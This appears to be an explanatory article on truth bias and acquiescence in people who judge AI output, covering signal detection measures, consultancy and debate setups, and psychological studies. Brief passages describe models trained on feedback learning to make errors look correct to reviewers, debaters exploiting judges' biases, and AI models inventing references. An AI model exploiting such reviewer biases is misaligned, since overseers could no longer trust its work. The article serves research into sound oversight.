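# Acquiescence and credulity biases in human judges of machine-produced arguments

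## What the human judge does, and how a leaning differs from a lack of skill

Credulity bias is the tendency to believe a claim merely because someone has made it, and acquiescence bias is the tendency to answer yes merely because someone has asked. Psychologists described both long before language models existed. They now matter in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers rely on people to judge what AI systems write, often on subjects those people do not know well. The judge is the person who decides whether to accept an AI's answer or argument. An argument is sound if it supports the correct answer without a decisive error. Any other argument is unsound, even if its conclusion is correct.

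### Approval as a training signal and as a check

Developers use human judges' verdicts to train a model, and people who use the model judge its work after training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or compare a model's outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. After training, an engineer might read code a model has written and decide whether to use it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement", and they see human judges becoming the weak link as outputs grow longer and more complex.

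The model may also know more than the judge. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for raters who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that human feedback can keep steering such models only if it stays accurate even after they pass expert level. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods in which AI helps people give accurate feedback on work they could not assess alone.

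Small errors in judges' approval matter more in training than elsewhere. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes a model's work towards looking correct to human judges, so the surviving errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument about future AI research agents, not a measurement, but it suggests why a consistent leaning in the judges is worse than the same amount of random error, which partly cancels out over thousands of ratings.

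People are still worth asking. Shi and colleagues had 416 raters judge 3,957 items from eight safety-related datasets, and took the most common answer among three raters for each item. Without AI help, these committees were right on 62.5% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that models found hard, so the near-tie is weak evidence about AI in general. But the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so the human verdicts clearly carried information that the model's answers lacked.

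### Four ways of putting an argument before a judge

Take the question whether 1,001 is a prime number, and a judge who cannot say offhand. (It is not prime: 7 × 143 = 1,001.)

In *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer the experimenters assigned, and the judge may ask it questions before deciding. In most experiments, the assigned answer is right half the time. An AI assigned to argue that 1,001 is prime might say that the number is odd, does not end in 5 and has digits that add up to 2, so it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. All of that is true, but a judge who takes it as proof has accepted an unsound argument. Kenton and colleagues say this even split between right and wrong answers simulates a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

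In *open consultancy*, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. A good model will usually pick "not prime" and show the factors. Sometimes it will argue for a wrong answer by mistake, with nobody to contradict it. In tests by Kenton and colleagues, which used AI models as judges, the consultant picked the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Everyday chatbot use is much like open consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares deployed systems in general to consultancy, since the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

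In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. The AI arguing for "not prime" can reply to the divisibility tests with "try 7", and the judge can then settle the question with one multiplication. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that telling the truth would be the most convincing strategy. Experiments have so far only partly supported this.

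In *critique*, an AI points out faults in an answer and the judge decides whether they are real. Given the answer "prime, because neither 2, 3 nor 5 divides it", a critic might point out that nobody tried 7, which is a decisive fault, or falsely claim that the digits add up to 3. A judge inclined to agree will agree with the critic, so the same inclination that lets bad answers through in consultancy can get good answers thrown out in critique.

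### From four outcomes to two numbers

Where the judge says yes or no to a single argument, the verdict can turn out in four ways.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Hit | Miss |
| Unsound argument | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The hit rate *h* is the fraction of sound arguments that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate *f* is the fraction of unsound arguments that the judge accepts. The rates of misses and correct rejections add no information, since they are 1 − *h* and 1 − *f*. A fair test needs both kinds of argument, because a judge who accepts 25 out of 25 sound arguments may be excellent or may accept everything. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) notes that researchers still surprisingly often test only one kind.

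Signal detection theory turns the two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of leaning. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as listening for a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among its later uses, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems for problems. The theory assumes that each argument gives the judge an impression of how well supported it is, and that the judge accepts every argument whose impression exceeds a certain strength. Sound arguments make a stronger impression on average, but some unsound arguments make a stronger impression than some sound ones.

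The function *z* converts rates to distances. It uses the normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero, with distance measured in standard deviations. For a proportion *p*, *z*(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of zero, so *z*(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above zero, so *z*(0.84) is about 1, and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The same change in a rate is a larger distance when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.13, while going from 94% to 99% is a step of 0.77.

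Sensitivity and criterion are then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(h) + z(f)]$$

Sensitivity, *d'*, is the difference between the average apparent support of sound arguments and that of unsound ones, in standard deviations. A judge with a *d'* of zero cannot tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the amount of apparent support the judge requires before accepting an argument, measured from the midpoint between those two averages. A negative *c* means the judge leans towards accepting arguments, and a positive *c* means the judge leans towards rejecting them.

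The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect, and when the spreads differ, *d'* changes with the judge's leaning. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also has no usable *z*. OECS describes the standard correction, which treats a judge who accepted all 25 sound arguments as having accepted 24.5 of them, a rate of 0.98.

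### Two judges with the same score

Suppose that Ruth and Owen each judge 200 arguments, half of them sound. Ruth accepts 70 of the sound arguments and 30 of the unsound ones, while Owen accepts 98 of the sound arguments and 58 of the unsound ones. Both are right 140 times, or 70% of the time. Ruth has no leaning but not much skill. Owen is considerably better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, but he is no more accurate than Ruth because he leans toward accepting and accepts nearly four arguments in five.

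We can try two remedies on each judge. The first is a stricter standard, perhaps prompted by a warning, which makes the judge accept only one unsound argument in ten and leaves skill unchanged. The second is more skill, through training or better evidence, which raises *d'* by 0.65 and leaves the criterion unchanged.

| | *h* | *f* | Accuracy | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
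| Owen | 98% | 58% | 70% | 1.85 | −1.13 |
| Ruth, stricter standard | 41% | 10% | 65% | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Owen, stricter standard | 72% | 10% | 81% | 1.85 | 0.36 |
| Ruth, more skill | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.70 | 0 |
| Owen, more skill | 99% | 45% | 77% | 2.50 | −1.13 |

The stricter standard raises Owen to 81% but lowers Ruth to 65%, because she can reject more bad arguments only by also rejecting most of the good ones. Extra skill helps Ruth more. It also helps Owen, but he would still accept 45% of the unsound arguments, which is a poor result for a safety check.

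Accuracy alone cannot show whether a judge lacks skill or leans towards one answer. OECS gives an example in which two people both have a *d'* of 2, but one scores 84% and the other 74%, purely because the second leans towards yes.

The difference has mattered in practice. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their criterion changes. That finding led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. Radiologists who disagreed about the same X-rays also differed partly in their criteria, and were later told to review all the images with a lenient standard first and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict standard.

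Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar split with AI advice. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and said whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor *d'* differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. A bare recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with working alone, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who knew more about the task had a higher *d'* but showed no difference in criterion. The baseline criterion was a cautious 1.16, so the advice made people less cautious without giving them an overall leaning towards yes. A yes in this task meant "the theme is there", which is not quite the same as "the AI is right".

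Some leaning towards taking the AI's advice improves the judge's accuracy when the AI is right more often than the judge. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) works this out with the same two measures.

### Where a leaning can come from

Several habits can produce a low criterion. *Truth bias* is the tendency to judge more messages true than their evidence warrants, so that the judge believes "1,001 is prime" largely because the AI asserted it. *Acquiescence* is the tendency to answer yes regardless of the claim, so that a judge who says yes when asked whether an argument is sound would also say yes when asked whether it is flawed. In the *fluency effect*, the judge takes how easy an argument feels to read as a sign that it is true or valid, and so accepts steps they would have doubted in clumsy prose.

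Fluency can lower *d'* as well as shift the criterion. If the unsound arguments happen to be better written than the sound ones, the judge's impressions of the two sets move closer together.

### Human error as a research problem

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They described debate as an amplifier. It may lead a judge to better answers than his own if he can follow and check arguments he could not have invented, but if he gladly accepts whatever suits his biases, it rewards debaters for exploiting them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only above some threshold of ability, and considered it unclear whether people are above it.

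Because language models could not yet hold a real debate in ordinary language, researchers proposed experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge. The experiments were meant to test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. This requires practised debaters, because people picked at random may lose when they lie simply because they lie badly, whereas with practice they would learn to succeed. A useful test also needs questions with known answers and plausible wrong ones, debaters who know more than the judge, some facts that the judge can check, and no giveaways such as tone of voice. In one of the researchers' own informal trials, on theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the lying expert after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding.

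AI systems can now play the debaters, but the questions about human judges are still relevant: whether one can identify good judges, whether their ability carries over from one subject to another, and whether training improves it. AISI, where Irving now works, studies such questions under the heading "Systematic human error". Its agenda assumes that a model has more expertise than its raters, that the quality of its outputs is knowable in principle, and that it is trained on the raters' preferences. The aim is to get good behaviour from the model despite the raters' limits. AISI treats this as mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good results from imperfect participants. Its sub-problems include whether to give more weight to confident raters, whether extra time for reflection is worth collecting fewer ratings, and whether people ignore AI assistance or follow it uncritically.

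Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that human judgments enter at every stage of training, from the choice of data to the auditing of finished systems, yet their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by expertise. Owen's trouble is roughly the first and Ruth's the last. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), several of the same researchers ask what human feedback signals measure. They argue that distortions psychologists have studied for decades contaminate the feedback behind AI systems already in use, and that researchers have rarely applied that literature to judgments of open-ended text.

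## Truth bias: do people believe first and check later?

Most measurements of truth bias come from experiments on lying, in which a volunteer tells a truth or a lie and a stranger judges which it was. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgements*, combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges and 6,651 messages. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 speakers, spending less than a minute on each. The judges had no training, no aids such as a polygraph, and seldom any incentive to be right.

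On average they were right 54% of the time, when a coin would have managed 50%. They recognised 61.3% of the truths but only 47.6% of the lies, which means they believed the other 52.4% of the lies. If a believed truth counts as a hit and a believed lie as a false acceptance, sensitivity and criterion come to

$$d' = z(0.613) - z(0.524) \approx 0.23$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(0.613) + z(0.524)] \approx -0.17$$

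Bond and DePaulo calculated *d'* separately for each group of judges and got an average of 0.24. That is very little skill; Ruth, the judge without a leaning in the earlier example, had a *d'* of 1.05. The judges also leaned mildly towards belief, but this barely lowered their accuracy. With the same *d'* and no leaning, they would have scored 54.8% instead of 54.5%.

The studies varied more in how often judges believed messages than in how accurately they judged them. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimated a between-study standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points for accuracy and 8.1 for the share of messages judged true. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths.

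These figures do not measure how well people judge arguments. Liars give few reliable signs of lying (Street, 2015, *ALIED*), so even a perfect judge of demeanour would have little evidence to use, but a reader who knows enough can often see the flaw in an unsound argument. The truth bias may also be weaker in writing. In the five comparisons Bond and DePaulo found, judges rated written transcripts as less truthful than video with sound, though they told truths from lies about equally well in both.

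In nearly nine-tenths of the groups in Bond and DePaulo's data, exactly half the messages were lies, far more than most people meet in a normal day. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the data with this even split in mind. People judge truths more accurately than lies, which is called the veracity effect, so their overall accuracy depends on the proportion of messages that are true. By the simple weighting behind the Park-Levine base-rate formula, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time if nine messages in ten were true.

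### Three explanations

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks people believe what they are told because it does not occur to them to do otherwise. His *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* starts from two premises: most people are honest most of the time, and communication could not function if listeners vetted every statement. Listeners therefore presume honesty and begin to doubt only when something triggers it, such as an obvious motive to lie or a clash with known facts. This presumption usually works well but leaves people open to occasional deception.

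A trigger does not always remove the leaning towards belief. In an experiment Levine ran as a graduate student with Steven McCornack, even the participants he had made most suspicious leaned towards belief, and he reports never seeing a leaning towards disbelief in his own data. He first put the leaning down to lazy thinking but later came to see it as useful, and he chose the word "default" partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

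If Levine is right that people normally don't consider whether they are being lied to, lie-detection experiments may understate how readily people believe, because asking participants "truth or lie?" makes them consider it. An engineer skimming an AI's explanation of some code gets no such prompt, and so may be more likely to believe it than those experiments suggest.

The "Spinozan" model goes further and holds that understanding a claim includes accepting it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, took the model from Baruch Spinoza and contrasted it with René Descartes's view that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. In the Spinozan model, a listener can reject a claim only by going back and marking it as false, which takes additional time and effort. If anything cuts this step short, the listener continues to believe the claim.

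Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so an untagged book is one that nobody has read yet. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves a lot of work when most of the books are non-fiction, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone has read it.

In Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account (ALIED), people have no default tendency to believe or disbelieve. Street distinguishes information about the particular statement, such as a confession that it is false, from general information about the setting, such as how often people there lie. He argues that people rely more on general information when the particular information is weaker. Signs of lying are weak and most everyday statements are true, so the sensible guess is "true". Where people expect lies, the same reasoning makes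 them lean towards disbelief, which Street says researchers have found in police officers.

| | Truth-default theory | Spinozan model | Adaptive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| On hearing a claim | People believe it without considering whether it is true | People accept it in the act of understanding it | People weigh what they know about the claim and the setting |
| Source of disbelief | A trigger | A second, effortful step | Evidence against the claim, or a setting where falsehood is common |
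| Effect of distraction | Unclear | People believe more false claims | People find the answer that is usual in that setting easier |
| If people expect most speakers to lie | They still lean towards belief unless triggers overcome it | They still accept each claim at first | They lean towards disbelief |

Street complains that truth-default theory is hard to test because its list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that causes disbelief can be counted as a trigger afterwards. Levine and Street have since set out the differences between their accounts in *Lie–truth judgments* (2024). The Spinozan model's prediction is much easier to falsify than either account's, and Gilbert and colleagues tested it directly.

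### Interrupting people before they can disbelieve

A Spinozan and a Cartesian mind reach the same verdicts if they have time to finish evaluating a claim. They should differ when interrupted, because the Spinozan mind will then mistake false claims for true ones but not the reverse.

In the first experiment, 35 students believed they were learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. They read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was made up. The word "true" or "false" usually followed. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students classified each statement as true, false, "no information" or "never seen".

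| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| True statements remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| False statements remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

The tone impaired memory for false statements but not for true ones, as the Spinozan model predicts. Correct answers for false statements fell by 20 percentage points, but "true" answers rose by only 12; the other 8 points went to "no information" or "never seen". If we count every answer except "true" as a rejection, *d'* fell from about 0.93 to 0.64 and *c* from 0.34 to 0.12, so the interrupted students were both worse at telling true statements from false ones and less cautious about answering "true".

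The students may have forgotten the label and guessed "true". Gilbert and colleagues replied that when students wrongly thought they recognised a new statement, they called it false (8%) more often than true (3%), whereas a habit of guessing "true" would produce the opposite. The students also took no longer to answer about interrupted statements, although they should have been slower if they were less sure. Both replies have some force, but the experiment was small. Each student was given only two interrupted statements of each kind, and the rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed statistical significance.

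A second experiment tested whether people can prepare themselves to disbelieve. Students watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face appeared, whether the man's happiness was real. Interruption reduced correct answers about fake smiles from 65% to 35%, while correct answers about real smiles went from 60% to 65%. Learning in advance that a smile was fake did not detectably reduce this effect. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that initial belief is largely outside voluntary control. With 18 people in the analysis and one interrupted face per person in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

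The third experiment used no tone. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, then speed-read some statements about it and judged others. Speed-reading a false statement made them more likely to call it true when they saw it again a few seconds later.

In 1993 Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone tested something closer to a real decision. As Brashier and Marsh (2020) describe the study in *Judging Truth*, participants read crime reports with true details in black type and false ones in red, then recommended prison terms. Half of them had to search for digits while they read. The false details affected the prison terms these distracted readers recommended, so a robber could get a longer term because of a gun mentioned only in red type.

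The false details also somewhat affected the undistracted readers. According to an essay on the site Read the Sequences, they recommended sentences of 7.03 years when the false details made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when the details excused it. This one-year gap is only suggestive, because Gilbert's group mostly tested the effect of distraction, not whether attentive readers lean towards belief.

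### What readers already know

A student who reads that a twyrin is a doctor has no knowledge to check the claim against. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, thought this might explain the results. They argue that readers ordinarily build a picture of the situation a text describes, and that they must notice what does not fit to build a sensible one. Checking would then be a routine part of understanding for readers with relevant knowledge.

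They repeated the interruption experiment with 36 psychology students and real claims. The students were sure about some topics, such as whether soft soap is edible, and unsure about others, such as whether toothpaste contains sulphur. When they were unsure, a distracting tone cut correct answers about false claims from 55% to 45%, much as Gilbert would expect. For false claims they could confidently reject, correct answers fell from 83% to 79%, which was not statistically significant.

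Richter and colleagues conclude that background knowledge lets people reject false information quickly and with little effort, but the data support a slightly weaker claim. The four-point fall only just missed significance, and percentages understate changes near the top of the scale. Converted to *z*, the fall is about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the uncertain claims. Knowledge clearly made people much more accurate and probably reduced the effect of distraction, but this experiment does not show that knowledge eliminated the effect.

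Their later experiments are harder to reconcile with the Spinozan model. Participants judged whether individual words in simple true or false statements were spelled correctly. False statements interfered with answering "yes" about the spelling, even though the statement's truth was irrelevant to the task. If disbelief required a slow, optional second step, it should not have interfered with a quick spelling check.

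Other critics object to the choice of claims. If we learn that "a twyrin is a doctor" is false, we still know almost nothing about twyrins, but if we learn that "the shop is open" is false, we know the shop is closed. Street reports that Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) think the evidence for the Spinozan model comes only from cases like the twyrin, where people have no background knowledge and the statement is uninformative. He also cites Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) among the work suggesting that disbelief need not take more mental resources than belief.

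Street's own experiments with Daniel Richardson suggest that the truth bias comes from guessing. Participants leaned towards "truth" when they had to choose between "truth" and "lie", but less so when they could also answer "unsure". A person who has already accepted a claim should have little reason to choose "unsure". The result does not rule out that people briefly believe a claim and correct themselves before answering, but such a brief belief would matter much less in practice.

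This casts serious doubt on the strong Spinozan claim that nobody can understand a sentence without believing it. There is better support for the narrower finding that busy people who know little about a subject tend to remember false claims as true, even after being told they are false. Unfortunately, many judges of AI output fit this description. Scalable oversight is meant for subjects on which the model knows more than the judge, so the points that matter most will often be more like the toothpaste question than the soap question.

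### Vigilance and its limits

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argue on evolutionary grounds that people are not naturally gullible. Speakers can gain by misleading listeners. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them, and they would stop listening. Human communication has survived, so listeners must have ways of filtering what they hear.

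Sperber and colleagues describe two kinds of filter, one for the source and one for the content. People judge whether a source is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits what they already know and is supported by good reasons. They can be vigilant in this way without being suspicious. A pedestrian on a busy pavement trusts others not to bump into him, but he still notices the one who is looking at his phone. Sperber and colleagues also point out that participants in Gilbert's experiments had no reason to care whether a twyrin was a doctor, so they had little reason to be on guard.

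Some of the evidence Street reviews fits this well. Four-year-olds believe some people more than others, and they use good evidence about a particular statement when they have it. Adults caught more lies about a crime when they knew where it had happened and what the thief had taken. In a 2013 study by Charles Bond and colleagues, people who knew what incentive a speaker had to lie were almost always right. Judges in the standard lying experiments may therefore have performed near chance more because they had little evidence to work with than because they cared little.

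In the same 2013 study, participants' accuracy fell to just under 80% when they could watch the speaker as well as knowing the incentive. The incentive was nearly decisive evidence, but they also gave weight to the weaker evidence from watching the speaker. Street accepts that his account does not explain how people choose between several clues about the same statement.

The evolutionary argument is also less reassuring when the speaker is a machine. At most, it shows that people's filters worked well enough against the speakers our ancestors met. Those filters rely on signs of ill will and incompetence, and an AI may be wrong without showing either. Judges can still check the content, but only as far as their knowledge allows.

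### A reader who trusts a source that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a source is right 95% of the time, and a reader believes everything in it without ever checking. She accepts every false claim she reads there, but is she biased?

The source's record is evidence, so her trust can be reasonable even though her false acceptance rate is 100%. Brashier and Marsh argue that if most claims are true, it is rational to start by assuming that a claim is true and then revise as evidence comes in. Without other evidence, the odds that any given claim is true are 19 to 1. She would do worse by rejecting claims at random, and checking them all would take all her time. Levine makes a similar point in IAI's *When to believe lies*, asking readers to imagine a world in which nobody presumes honesty and everyone gets stuck verifying everything.

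Truth bias means judging more claims true than the evidence warrants, so a judge can generally trust a source without being biased if she responds properly to further evidence. Suppose a source makes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true and 50 are false. She cannot find the cited reference for 19 of the true claims (2%) and 25 of the false ones (half), so a claim with a missing reference is more likely false than true. If she notices that the reference is missing and still believes the claim, she is biased, even though 95% of the source's claims are true.

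She is right 950 times if she believes everything and 956 times if she rejects the claims with missing references. Her accuracy rises by only 0.6 percentage points, even though the number of false claims she accepts falls from 50 to 25. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that checking references was a waste of time.

Whether to believe an unchecked claim also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the odds are 19 to 1 that the claim is true, believing it is the better choice unless accepting a false claim does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. Believing without checking is reasonable in a pub quiz, but probably not for code that controls a hospital's drug pumps.

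A judge would also be biased if she kept believing claims by default in a setting where they are often false. In a consultancy experiment where the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, she would be right 50% of the time if she believed everything. Street's account predicts that she would adjust if she knew the odds had changed. The Spinozan model predicts that she would still accept each claim at first, and would need enough remaining mental energy to reject the false half.

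Most people lean only slightly towards belief. In their experiments, Brashier and Marsh found that people seldom called an unfamiliar, ambiguous claim "definitely true", and the average answer on a six-point scale was only 0.30 above the midpoint. If most statements in daily life are true, this is more cautious than the base rate would justify, perhaps because people expect psychologists to include some false ones.

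### When the reader knows that a machine wrote it

The explanations of truth bias imply different effects when the author is an AI. If people initially believe a claim just by understanding it, the author should make no difference to that initial belief. On Street's account, an AI author should make people much more or much less likely to believe the claim, because they will fall back on whatever they think machines are usually like.

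Bond and DePaulo explain truth bias by suggesting that people picture liars as guilty, tormented characters and hesitate to accuse an ordinary speaker of being one. If this reluctance were the main cause, the bias should be weaker with machines, because people can say that an AI's proof is wrong without accusing it of anything.

Levine developed his theory for humans communicating with other humans. In *Automated Trust* (2026), he extends it to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI had made up. He argues that people do not consider whether information is true unless a trigger prompts them to, and that a neatly formatted reference provides no trigger. The example fits the theory, but the students could equally have suspected a problem and not cared.

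Experiments so far give mixed results. In Benk and Miller's word-theme task, participants who saw an AI's recommendations became less cautious than those who worked alone, so a machine adviser evidently does not make people more cautious by itself. In *When an AI Says It Is False* (2026), Liao, Lee and colleagues asked 291 American adults about automated and human fact-checkers. Trust varied with how far the system made participants think of algorithms as more objective and precise than humans, or as lacking human judgment. In a news report from Penn State's Bellisario College of Communications, Liao recommends that fact-checking programs help people see what AI does well and badly, instead of relying on their outdated ideas about machines.

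The experiment fits Street's account better than it fits a fixed default, since people seem to consult their beliefs about the source. But participants assessed a fact-checker's verdict on someone else's claim, which is a different task from following an AI's own argument.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, came closer to that task. They collected 51 debates, 38 of them between a person and a language model and the rest between two models. The models often moved participants and audiences towards their side, most noticeably when people listened to a debate without knowing that an AI was involved. People who knew or suspected it were more critical of the AI's arguments.

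This is the most direct evidence that knowing an argument came from a machine makes people less inclined to believe it, though it comes from a small study of models that are now well out of date. Participants chose their own topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, and most of these had no known right answer. The study therefore doesn't show whether the more critical listeners became better at spotting bad arguments or just rejected more of everything.

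## Acquiescence: saying yes to whatever is asked

A judge who approves a bad argument may have believed it, or may simply have said yes. Acquiescence differs from truth bias in that it is a response to the form of a question rather than to a claim. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes a demonstration that involved no claim at all. Experimenters had an answer in mind, either "agree" or "disagree", and asked people to guess it without telling them any question. People guessed "agree" much more often.

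To separate acquiescence from credulity, researchers ask one random group of judges a question and another group its reverse. A judge who believed the argument would say yes to one version and no to the other, while an acquiescent judge would say yes to either.

### Estimating how many people say yes regardless

Suppose 70% of judges say yes to "Is the argument valid?" and 50% of a comparable group say yes to "Does it contain an error?" If all of them were answering on the content, the two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Let *a* be the fraction of judges who say yes regardless, and *v* the fraction of the rest who think the argument valid. Then

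$$a + (1-a)\,v = 0.70$$

$$a + (1-a)(1-v) = 0.50$$

Adding the equations gives 1 + *a* = 1.20, so *a* = 0.20. Putting that into the first equation gives *v* = 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. So 62.5% of the judges who answered based on the content think the argument is valid. Some of them may think so because of truth bias, which reversing the question does not remove.

Survey researchers often assume instead that acquiescence raises the share of yes answers to both versions by the same amount. The estimate is then 60%, the average of the 70% who called the argument valid and the 50% who denied that it contained an error. This is lower than 62.5% because it keeps the yes-sayers in the total, counting half of them as judging the argument valid and half as judging it flawed.

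Both estimates depend on the two questions being exact opposites. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) warn in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that positive and negative wordings often aren't exact opposites. A careful judge might think an argument valid overall but notice a small slip, and so say yes to both questions. If 5% of the judges who answer on the content do this, *a* falls to about 16%. Asking about a "decisive error" would reduce the problem. The method also measures only the surplus of yes-sayers over people who always say no, so if 5% of the judges always said no, *a* would be 25%.

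### Politeness, deference and saving effort

Krosnick reports that across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Saris and colleagues list three explanations for such gaps and say each has some support. Some people are agreeable by temperament and want to avoid friction. Others take the statement to be the researcher's own opinion and defer to someone they see as more expert or of higher status. Still others *satisfice*, meaning they settle for an answer that is good enough.

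Krosnick divides answering a question properly into four steps: working out what the question means, searching memory for relevant information, combining it into a judgment, and choosing the response that fits. In weak satisficing, people take all four steps, but carelessly. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgment and look for an answer that seems reasonable and is easy to defend. Agreeing with whatever the question asserts is one such answer. People are more likely to satisfice when the task is hard, when they are less able to do it, or when they have little motivation.

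These explanations apply differently to paid raters of AI output. Politeness should matter less when a rater fills in a web form and never meets anyone. Deference could persist if raters assume the developer thinks highly of its own model. Satisficing is the biggest concern, because a rater on the fortieth long proof of the day has a hard task, may not know the subject, and is probably tired.

### How large the effect is

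In 2023 the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts published a study in which they asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. For each question, they randomly gave each person either the original statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its reverse, "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". On all but one question, more people appeared to hold the belief when they could express it by agreeing than when they had to disagree. For example, 64% agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% disagreed with the statement that he had not. The gap was far smaller on some questions. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the bias.

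Some of these people may have believed what they read instead of agreeing automatically. Truth-default theory predicts that people who have never heard a rumour will tend to believe whichever version the survey states. A question such as "Does it contain an error?" asserts nothing for them to believe, so it measures yes-saying more cleanly.

Hill and Roberts also reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as earlier survey research had found. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, traced this result to a coding error. In a survey of 2,055 Americans, the survey company Lucid had coded 14 people's education as −3105, meaning "none of the above", and the analysis treated this as a real value on an eight-step scale. Without those 14 people, the pattern reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees seemed to acquiesce most. Hill and Roberts promptly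 published a correction.

Cruz and colleagues suspected that some participants had falsely claimed to be postgraduates. People who lie about themselves in paid surveys may also answer other questions carelessly. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment on the original platform and on Bovitz, a panel with better-quality respondents, where they could check each person's stated education against the company's records.

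| Survey | People analysed | Gap between versions | Change in gap per step of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Lucid, 2020 | 1,400 | 14.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Repeat on the same platform, 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Repeat on Bovitz, 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points (not significant) |

The gap here corresponds to *a* in the worked example, so about 5% of people on the better panel, and 12% to 15% on the worse one, behaved as if they said yes whatever they were asked. The link with education disappeared on Bovitz. On the original platform, a weak link remained even among people who passed every attention check, so such checks do not reliably remove careless respondents.

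The basic effect survives this critique, but it is much smaller among better respondents. The two panels may differ in other ways, so carelessness may not explain the whole difference. Even so, developers should not assume that their raters acquiesce as much as an anonymous online sample, or that they do not acquiesce at all.

### False correlations between answers

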